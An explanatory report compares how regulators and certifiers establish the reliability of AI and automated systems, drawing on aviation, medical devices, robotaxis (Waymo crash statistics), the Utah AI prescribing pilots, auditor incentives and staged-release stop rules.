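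A buyer could easily confuse these certificates, which mean different things. Only the test of language-model applications measures how often a system is wrong. BSI already certified company-wide AI management, which is even less directly related to how often a system fails. Biometric Update advises buyers to check what the company assessed, which requirements it used, who did the work and what recognition the certificate has.

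A partnership between the German certifier TÜV SÜD and the testing company QuantPi comes closer to demonstrated reliability. QuantPi reports results with confidence limits instead of a benchmark score alone, and TÜV SÜD, which is a notified body for machinery, will accept them as evidence. The method is practical for outside assessors because it does not require access to a model's weights or training data. Without further assumptions, though, it needs as many failure-free cases as any other test that only observes outputs. The press release announcing the partnership gives no test results.

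TÜV SÜD also says that few established procedures exist for turning AI test results into evidence for certification. International standards bodies are still developing the ISO/IEC 22440 series, which is meant to provide requirements and guidance for AI in safety functions. Until it is ready, each certifier has to decide how much testing is enough.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who decides | What the applicant files | Main proof | Updates | Failure rate for the AI itself |
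|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation (proposed) | EASA | Data, training and test records | Learning assurance | Developer analyses the impact and repeats the affected work | None fixed, though a numerical bound is expected |
| US aviation | FAA | A compliance method agreed for each project | Measured characteristics of the finished model | New version goes through assurance again | None fixed |
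| US medical devices | FDA | 510(k), De Novo or premarket application | Equivalence or clinical data | New submission for significant changes, unless an approved plan covers them | None |
| US road vehicles | Manufacturer | No federal application for most vehicles | Vehicle standards that do not test driving software | Manufacturer decides, and NHTSA can order a recall | None |
| British road vehicles (from 2027) | Ministers | Application for authorisation | Safe and legal driving, judged against safety principles | Ministers can change or withdraw the authorisation | None |
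| EU fully automated vehicles | National approval authority | Safety documentation and test results | Audit and tests | Changes to the approved type go back to the authority | Indicative 10<sup>-7</sup> deaths per hour |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Provider, or a notified body for some biometric systems | Technical documentation and declaration | Conformity with the Act, ideally through standards | New assessment for substantial changes | Provider sets its own thresholds |

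A company that sells in several markets may have to produce different evidence for the same system. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification could make learned systems too expensive for aviation. They recommend joint FAA and EASA trial projects and wider use of the existing agreement under which each agency accepts the other's findings. As manufacturers, they would benefit from a single approval. Their proposal would work best if the agencies first settled whether an applicant has to prove the quality of its process or the performance of its model. An applicant that has documented only one may have to return to the data or run new tests to show the other.

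## How certification differs for public and private operators

The reliability of an applicant's evidence depends on the people who produce and check it, and their incentives depend on who operates the system, who certifies it and who pays the certifier. A police force and a private security company could buy the same face-recognition software but face different assessors and penalties. One organisation can also hold more than one of these roles, as an army does when it certifies its own drones.

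| System | Operator | Certifier | Who pays the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner in the United States | Airline | FAA, with many findings made by the manufacturer's staff | Public funds for the FAA, the manufacturer for its own staff |
| Medical AI in the EU | Hospital or doctor | Notified body | Manufacturer, which also chooses the body |
| Recruitment AI in the EU | Employer | The AI's provider | The provider |
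| US military aircraft | Armed service | An airworthiness authority in the same service | Public funds |
| Private spacecraft carrying NASA astronauts | Private company | NASA | Public funds |

### What makes an operator careful

Private operators can lose money through lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and customers who move to a competitor. Cruise lost its permits and its business after one badly handled accident, while its main rival kept growing. This financial pressure weakens when an accident could do more harm than the company can pay for.

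Suppose a company with $50 million in assets runs an AI system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $50,000 a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 million a year on removing the risk, although the expected harm is ten times that amount. If the law required $500 million of liability insurance, a premium that matched the risk would be about $500,000 a year, still less than the cost of removing the risk.

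Public operators rarely go bankrupt or lose customers to a competitor. Their managers need political approval for extra spending, and voters may blame them for delay as well as for accidents. The law may also protect public operators from some lawsuits. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence but exempts discretionary decisions based on policy. The government might have to compensate a patient if a nurse at a federal hospital misused a prescribing AI, but could argue that the hospital's decision to adopt the AI was exempt.

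### Public and private plants under the same law

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested whether these differences affect compliance by comparing public and private operators that do the same job under the same American environmental laws. Their data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

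Some researchers expected public operators to break the rules more often than private ones, for two reasons. A private firm can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to win political support for it. Regulators also find it harder to punish a public body, because the public they serve ends up paying the fine, and they can't realistically threaten to close a town's only water supplier.

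The statistical models allowed for differences such as the operator's size, earlier violations, local poverty and the state.

| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | About 1 percentage point more likely (9% above the average) | Yes |
| High-priority clean air violation | About 1 percentage point more likely (20% above the average) | Yes |
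| Drinking water health violations | 0.02 more per year (14%) | Yes |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 0.18 more per year (29%) | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement for a drinking water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

The differences in compliance are consistent but small, and the evidence on punishment is weaker. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter instead of only power plants and hospitals, public ownership no longer had a significant effect on compliance. Public operators may also have harder jobs in ways the models did not account for.

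The largest gap, in monitoring violations, is the most relevant to AI. These occur when a utility fails to take samples, analyse them properly or report the results. Certifying an AI system depends on similar work, so an authority should expect some public agencies to neglect it and should not count on fines to correct the neglect. The study does not show that an AI system would fail more often in public hands, since the difference in health violations was only one a year for every 50 utilities. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), a press release about the study, notes that privatisation is not the only remedy. Governments could also give agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

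### Nuclear plants after deregulation

From the late 1990s, about half of American nuclear reactors moved from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected the whole industry.

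Hausman found that the sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes caused by malfunctions, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation exposure among workers. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The plants also produced more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that deregulation and the mergers that followed were associated with a 10% rise in operating efficiency, mostly from fewer and shorter shutdowns.

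Hausman's explanation is that a nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so each day of shutdown loses the owner a lot of money. A malfunction can lead to a long shutdown, so the owner has a reason to maintain the plant well. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less reason to do so.

Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai disputed the size of the effect in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019). After correcting what they considered problems with the data and method, they found a much smaller reduction in emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the reduction was no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). It is safer to conclude that the sales did not visibly make the plants less safe than to conclude that they made them safer.

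The study is also limited evidence about public and private ownership. American "public utilities" are mostly investor-owned companies, so the sales generally moved reactors from one kind of private owner to another. It compares regulated pricing with market pricing.

Hausman adds that the result depends on a strong safety regulator that can shut down unsafe plants, and may not hold for a plant about to close. The same mechanism could work for a robotaxi company, which earns nothing while its cars are suspended. It would be weaker for a developer that has already sold its software, or for a prescribing AI whose errors take weeks to appear. None of these studies could measure the risk of a meltdown, so they rely on minor events as a sign of rare disasters, as a robotaxi regulator would if it estimated the risk of deaths from injuries.

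### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. In Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the researchers worked with that regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for a reform with four parts:

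1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

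Under the old arrangement, 29% of the time auditors falsely reported that a factory met the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well under the estimated cost of doing one properly, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements. The false reporting happened even though the rules limited how many years in a row an auditor could work for one factory, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated.

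The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Because every factory in the reform got all the changes together, Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each one contributed.

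As in the old arrangement, the manufacturer chooses and pays the EU's notified bodies. The 29% figure doesn't carry over to them, since everyone involved in Gujarat already thought the audits unreliable. But the incentive is the same, and the conflict of interest can make a test less reliable than its stated confidence. If the laboratory falsely reports a pass for one in ten of the bad systems that fail a test at 95% confidence, a bad system's chance of passing can rise from 5% to 14.5% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1). A longer test cannot bring it below 10%.

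AI tests are in some ways easier to check than factory emissions, because a second laboratory can run the same software version on the same cases. The prescribing AI's test of 30,000 cases at $50 each costs $1.5 million, and repeating 20% of the cases would add $300,000. But a test that allows no failures is easy to corrupt, because the laboratory may need to hide only one. A 20% check would catch that failure one time in five, so to deter the laboratory, the penalty would have to be more than five times what it gains by hiding the failure. If the laboratory had to hide ten failures, the check would catch at least one 89% of the time.

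### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In delegated certification, a regulator lets the applicant's staff make some findings on its behalf. Under an FAA programme that Congress required, Boeing employees acted as the agency's authorised representatives.

The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, had a new software function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of two sensors to measure the wing's angle to the airflow. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), faulty readings from that sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots could not recover, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

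The aircraft's approval depended on federal guidelines that assumed pilots would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee found Boeing had withheld this result, although no rule required Boeing to tell the FAA or its customers.

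Because Boeing assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight, its analysis gave the failure a lower severity rating, "major". The FAA allows major failures 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones, and it bans single points of failure only for catastrophic ones. At the FAA's limits, a fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would have a major failure every 25 days and a catastrophic one every 685 years. More software testing would not have exposed the problem, because MCAS did what its designers intended when it received a false reading.

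In their report, the committee's majority staff blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They documented cases in which authorised representatives failed to pass safety information to the agency. The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a narrower conclusion. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the FAA and Boeing had followed established procedures, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Both accounts describe an unsafe aircraft that complied with the rules.

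In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical new design feature until the agency has checked the assumptions about human behaviour itself. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with those employees' work.

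The Act still allowed the FAA to delegate certification work. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. AI regulators are likely to face the same shortage, since developers employ most of the people who understand their models. Regulators could copy the Act's main rule and do their own tests of developers' assumptions about how people will behave. For example, if a developer claims that doctors will catch a prescribing AI's dangerous orders, the regulator could measure how often they do before delegating anything else.

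### Governments that certify their own systems

American law exempts aircraft that government agencies use for public tasks, such as firefighting and police work, from most civil certification. These aircraft must still follow the rules of the airspace, but the agency that flies an aircraft decides whether it is fit to fly. A police department could therefore put the runway network on its own aircraft without FAA approval, but it would need that approval if the aircraft carried paying passengers.

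Each US armed service certifies its own aircraft through an airworthiness authority that is separate from the office buying them. The military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, grades risks by severity and probability, and a senior enough official may accept even a high risk. This gives the services flexibility that an airline does not have, but it also means that the organisation accepting the risk is the one that wants the aircraft.

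The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires an additional review for many autonomous weapons, in which senior officials must approve them before development and again before use. It exempts some types, including certain defensive systems that people supervise, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It asks developers to minimise the probability of failures but sets no maximum failure rate.

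NASA's commercial crew programme, which buys flights from private companies, allows an average estimated risk of losing the crew of at most 1 in 270 for a mission of up to 210 days to the International Space Station. Demonstrating this by testing alone at 95% confidence would take 808 missions without a loss. NASA certified SpaceX's Crew Dragon in 2020 after one test flight without a crew and one with a crew, so it relied mainly on models of how components could fail. The estimated risk for Crew Dragon was 1 in 276, just inside the limit.

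Private passengers on the same spacecraft do not have this protection, because the government sets stricter safety requirements for flights it buys than for flights it only regulates. Congress has barred the FAA until 2028 from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, with narrow exceptions. The FAA licenses launches to protect people on the ground, and passengers sign a statement that they accept the risk.

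### Rules for government use of AI

A memorandum that the White House's budget office issued in April 2025 (M-25-21) requires US federal agencies to test some AI systems before using them. The requirement applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system in ways that reflect its expected use, assess its impact, monitor it and give affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

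An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office and review it every year. The memorandum sets no maximum failure rate and requires no outside certifier, so the agency chooses the test, judges the result and can waive the test altogether. The memorandum also provides for no fine, and Konisky and Teodoro's findings suggest that a fine would be a weak remedy for skipped testing. Publishing the test results would let outsiders see which agencies had complied.

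The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that governments use solely for military, defence or national security purposes. For other public uses, it is sometimes stricter than for private ones and sometimes more lenient:

| Subject | Rule for public users |
|---|---|
| Effects on rights | Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using most of the Act's listed high-risk systems. Most private users need not. |
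| Police use of live face recognition in public places | The Act bans this except for a few serious purposes, which need approval from a court or an independent authority. |
| Who assesses biometric systems for police, migration and asylum authorities | Where an outside assessment is necessary, a public supervisory authority does it in place of a private notified body. |
| Emergencies | Police and civil protection authorities may start using a high-risk system before its assessment, but must request authorisation without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop and discard the results. |
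| Registration | Police, migration and border systems go into a section of the EU database that the public cannot see. |
| Fines | Each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies. |

Most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, though the restrictions on live face recognition took effect in February 2025. When a public authority replaces the private notified body, the applicant no longer chooses and pays its assessor. But the authority belongs to the same state as the police force it assesses. The Act reduces this concern by giving the job to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. Secret registration still stops journalists and researchers from checking the authority's work.

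### Public certifiers, private certifiers and insurers

A public certifier's main advantage is that an applicant cannot replace it with a more lenient one. It can charge a fee, as the FDA does, without the same conflict of interest, because the company pays whether or not it gets approval. Some evidence also suggests that careful public review improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors whose operating licences took 1% longer to review had 0.4% fewer reportable safety events per month. At that rate, doubling the review time would be associated with about 24% fewer events. The study controls for many differences between reactors, but reactors with long reviews may have differed in ways it could not measure.

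The 737 MAX shows that a public certifier can lack the knowledge or independence to challenge a large applicant. The public may also be unable to sue the certifier. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), a case about a fatal fire on a Boeing 707, the Supreme Court held that the government was not liable for certifying the aircraft because choosing how closely to check a manufacturer's work was a protected policy decision.

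Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, the court let a family sue the government over a polio vaccine that they said officials had licensed without the required test data, because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific legal duty. A government certifier would therefore be easier to hold to account under a law that required 30,000 failure-free cases than under one that asked for "adequate testing".

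Competing private certifiers can hire specialists faster than a government can and handle more applications. The Gujarat experiment shows the danger of letting applicants choose among them. Europe had a similar warning when the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid it from the auditors of TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified its quality system. A French appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. EU law now requires notified bodies to inspect such manufacturers without notice. A regulator could go further and copy the Gujarat reform by assigning the laboratory, paying it from a common fund and repeating some of its tests.

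Insurers have their own money at stake, so they want an accurate estimate of risk. Insurers that refuse to cover untested systems act as certifiers in practice. They have done this before, when they helped to fund Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s. But an insurer may accept a dangerous system at a high enough price, and it estimates that price from past claims, which a new AI system does not have. One faulty update could also cause claims from thousands of customers at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI, and an insurer that excludes this harm has no reason to examine the system.

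Experience with nuclear power suggests that premiums alone are a weak incentive. In one older set of figures, the average reactor paid about $800,000 a year for private liability cover, and its safety record could lower this by 20% or raise it by 30%. Premiums for the best and worst records therefore differed by $400,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour loses that much revenue in ten hours of shutdown, so a regulator that can close the plant has far more influence than the plant's insurer.

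American law also caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, which reduces insurers' potential losses. *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, a blog post from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that the cap distorts what plant owners buy. According to the post, after the Fukushima accident owners spent many millions of dollars on portable pumps and generators to prevent a meltdown, which would also destroy their plant, but nothing on filters to limit the harm to neighbours if one occurred.

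An insurer could do little to certify a federal agency's AI, because the US government generally pays claims from public funds instead of buying insurance.

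## Releasing in stages and completing the evidence in use

Some evidence for a system can only come from using it. A robotaxi company would need to run something close to a commercial fleet to drive the 275 million failure-free miles that RAND calculated. Even a large fleet is not enough for the strictest limits, since 1,000 aircraft would take about 1,600 years to complete the runway network's test.

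A staged release lets an authority collect such evidence while limiting the harm if the system is worse than expected. The operator starts with few cases, and people check the system's output before or soon after it takes effect. A stop rule specifies in advance which events will halt the service. At set review points, the authority decides whether to expand the service. The runway network could begin in shadow mode, estimating the aircraft's position without controlling the steering. Engineers would compare its estimates with a trusted source afterwards. Shadow mode puts nobody at risk, but it cannot show how pilots would respond to the network's errors.

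### How fast to widen a release

By the rule of three, n cases without a failure show a failure rate below about 3/n. If the next stage has k times as many cases, it could therefore have up to about 3k failures. A next stage of the same size could have up to about three failures, and one ten times as large could have up to about 30. This holds at any scale, so going from 100 cases to 1,000 more risks as many failures as going from a million to ten million more.

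An observer who relies only on the record, like the one Littlewood and Strigini described, would give a stage k times as large as everything before it a 1/(1 + k) chance of passing without a failure. That chance is 50% when k is 1 and 9% when k is 10. An authority can justify faster growth if it has other evidence, or if reviewers catch errors before they do harm. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the tenfold stage risks about three harmful failures instead of 30.

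### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for companies testing AI products. In October 2026 it let Nolla Health, a New York start-up, issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The details in the table's first three columns come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), although some other coverage describes the last check as weekly.

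| Stage | Patients | Physician's check | Error rate shown at 95% confidence, if reviewers find no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out | Below 3% |
| 2 | Next 400 | Every prescription, weekly, after it goes out | Below 0.6% |
| 3 | All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month | Below 0.3% after 5,000 more patients |

Even if the AI made no errors in the first stage, it could still write up to 12 wrong prescriptions for the next 400 patients, who may start treatment before a doctor looks at their case. In the third stage, reviewers would check a 10% sample, so on average they would see one in ten of the AI's errors.

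These figures also depend on what counts as an error. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. If doctors disagree with 4% of its decisions, the first 100 patients should produce about four disagreements, with only a 2% chance of none. A record with no errors is therefore realistic only if most disagreements don't count as errors, and someone has to decide which ones count before the results come in.

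Five hundred patients are too few to reveal many kinds of harm:

- A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 39% chance of appearing at least once, and one that affects one in 10,000 has a 5% chance.
- If 5% of patients have a skin tone that the software reads poorly, the 500 include only 25 of them. No errors among those 25 would show only that their error rate is below 11%.
- A patient who leaves out a pregnancy looks eligible to the AI and to a doctor who reads the same form.
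- A skin cancer that the AI mistakes for a spot, or bacteria that slowly become resistant to an antibacterial cream, might not come to light until long after the review.

The pilot's main protection is therefore its narrow scope. It covers eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it excludes severe acne, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems, and that Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. Patients also have weekly check-ins. An error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable under these conditions, but would not be for a blood thinner. Nolla is exploring birth control, and its adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13. The acne record would provide very little evidence about the safety of either expansion.

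### The earlier renewal pilot

Since January 2026, another company, Doctronic, has used AI to renew existing prescriptions in Utah. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that 192 drugs are eligible. Physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewal goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a commentary by the physician Azra Bihorac. If the checks found no errors, they would show an error rate for that group below 1.2% after the first stage and below 0.24% after the second.

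TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the state's published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

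Later figures, which journalists obtained from the state, cover 2,317 requests from January to September. The AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. The rate of such cases is uncertain without the number of reviews, but it would be 0.6% if physicians had reviewed all 2,317 requests and more than 2% if they had reviewed only the completed ones. Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

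An absence of reported harm is weak evidence here. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report adverse outcomes it "becomes aware" of, but a patient who ends up in hospital after a bad renewal may never tell a service that charged $4. The agreement also frees the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient, which makes such cases harder to trace. Bihorac quotes independent researchers who say that no public evidence shows the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. If it can't, a reviewer who judges only the information the AI gathered could miss the same problems as the AI.

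Because it is small, the pilot also produces evidence slowly. At 2,317 requests in nine months, it would take almost ten years to collect the 30,000 failure-free cases needed to show a failure rate below 10<sup>-4</sup>. The state is checking the company's figures with ten volunteer clinicians, and in October it announced outside evaluators for its health pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

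On 24 November the office published a draft law on AI in medicine. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before the output reaches that patient, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). By that definition, only the first stage of each pilot has meaningful review. Checks made after the output reaches the patient still supply evidence and can limit how long an error lasts, but they do not prevent the error.

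### Waymo's record

Waymo has collected more evidence from service than any other robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers over the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
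|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

These figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones where they would have had 58. Waymo builds the benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
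2. It counts the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes, because its own record counts each Waymo that crashes. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.
4. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.

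The fourth step is the easiest to dispute, but the result does not depend on it. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. The researchers read companies' accounts of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including doubtful cases. This left 64 crashes by driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes and no fatal ones.

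| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Treatment of crashes that people do not report | Raises the human injury rate | Leaves out minor Waymo crashes |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The two reductions are nearly equal, although the human rates differ by a factor of 2.5. In San Francisco the human rates differ fivefold (6.71 against 1.27), probably in large part because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where it drives most. The reductions agree because each comparison applies the same method to Waymo and to human drivers. Comparing Waymo's own rate with the IIHS human rate would give a reduction of only 55%. A regulator should therefore set the definition of a crash and the benchmark before looking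 at the result.

The IIHS results also varied by city. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher (4% according to Carrier Management, 2026). But the Austin figure is based on two crashes in about 550,000 miles, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from one-eighth to almost four times that of human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

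### Why 271 million miles is not RAND's demonstration

Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million failure-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but it does not meet the conditions of their test.

The miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because dividing them would leave too little data in each part, and it relies on a safety case and its own tests to approve each new release. The pooled record therefore describes the average of past versions. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), so it was adding about 17 million a month. One month without a death would show only that a version's death rate was no higher than about 16 times the human rate.

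A failure-free test also allows no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco struck a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate in RAND's calculation includes deaths regardless of fault, so this death would count too. If testers had allowed for one death in advance, the test would have required 435 million miles.

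There are also too few miles to measure deaths separately. In the four cities that IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, or six times in 271 million. If Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes over that distance, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it counts deaths together with serious injuries because it has too few miles for a significant result on deaths alone.

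Waymo has completed the demonstration for injuries. By RAND's method, detecting a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles, and Waymo has driven more than that with an improvement four times as large. It has had three serious crashes where 58 were expected, which implies a reduction of at least 87% at 95% confidence, if the benchmark is right. The claim about deaths still has to be inferred from injuries. That inference is stronger for Waymo than it would be for a company with only minor crashes on record, because Waymo's reduction is larger for more severe crashes.

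### Objections to the comparison

The average driver is a low standard, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. Waymo replies that its comparison is meant to show the effect on present conditions, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. The reduction is also large enough to answer much of the objection. If careful drivers have 30% to 60% fewer injury crashes than average, the range roughly estimated for deaths, Waymo's rate would still be less than half of theirs.

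Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Of these, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes involving occupied cars. An empty car has fewer people to injure, so part of the reduction in injuries is not due to driving skill. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

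Extra traffic could offset the benefit, as Teoh and colleagues also note. Waymo argues that travel would have to rise by over 80% to cancel it, but the threshold is much higher. With injury crashes 82% lower per mile, more than five robotaxi miles would have to replace each mile of human driving.

The record also provides little evidence about other places and companies. Analysts cited by Quartz point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, limited his conclusion to safety "on a limited scale". IIHS judged the crashes independently but took the mileage from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report it.

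After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by consistent data over millions of miles, not by one viral video. That is sound advice for estimating a crash rate, but regulators also need to respond to single incidents, which can expose faults that don't show up in the rate. Waymos, for example, kept passing stopped school buses without hitting a child.

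### Stop rules

A stop rule specifies which events will pause a release and who must agree before it restarts. For minor errors, the trigger can be a count. For example, an authority that tolerates one minor prescribing error in 1,000 could review 500 cases and count the errors.

| Pause after | Chance of pausing a system that errs once in 1,000 | Chance of pausing a system that errs once in 100 |
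|---|---|---|
| 1 error | 39% | 99% |
| 2 errors | 9% | 96% |
| 3 errors | 1.4% | 88% |

Pausing after three errors seems sensible if the errors cause a rash. If they could kill, the authority should pause after one, even though this will often interrupt a system that meets the limit. A pause is much less disruptive than a permanent ban, so false alarms are easier to tolerate.

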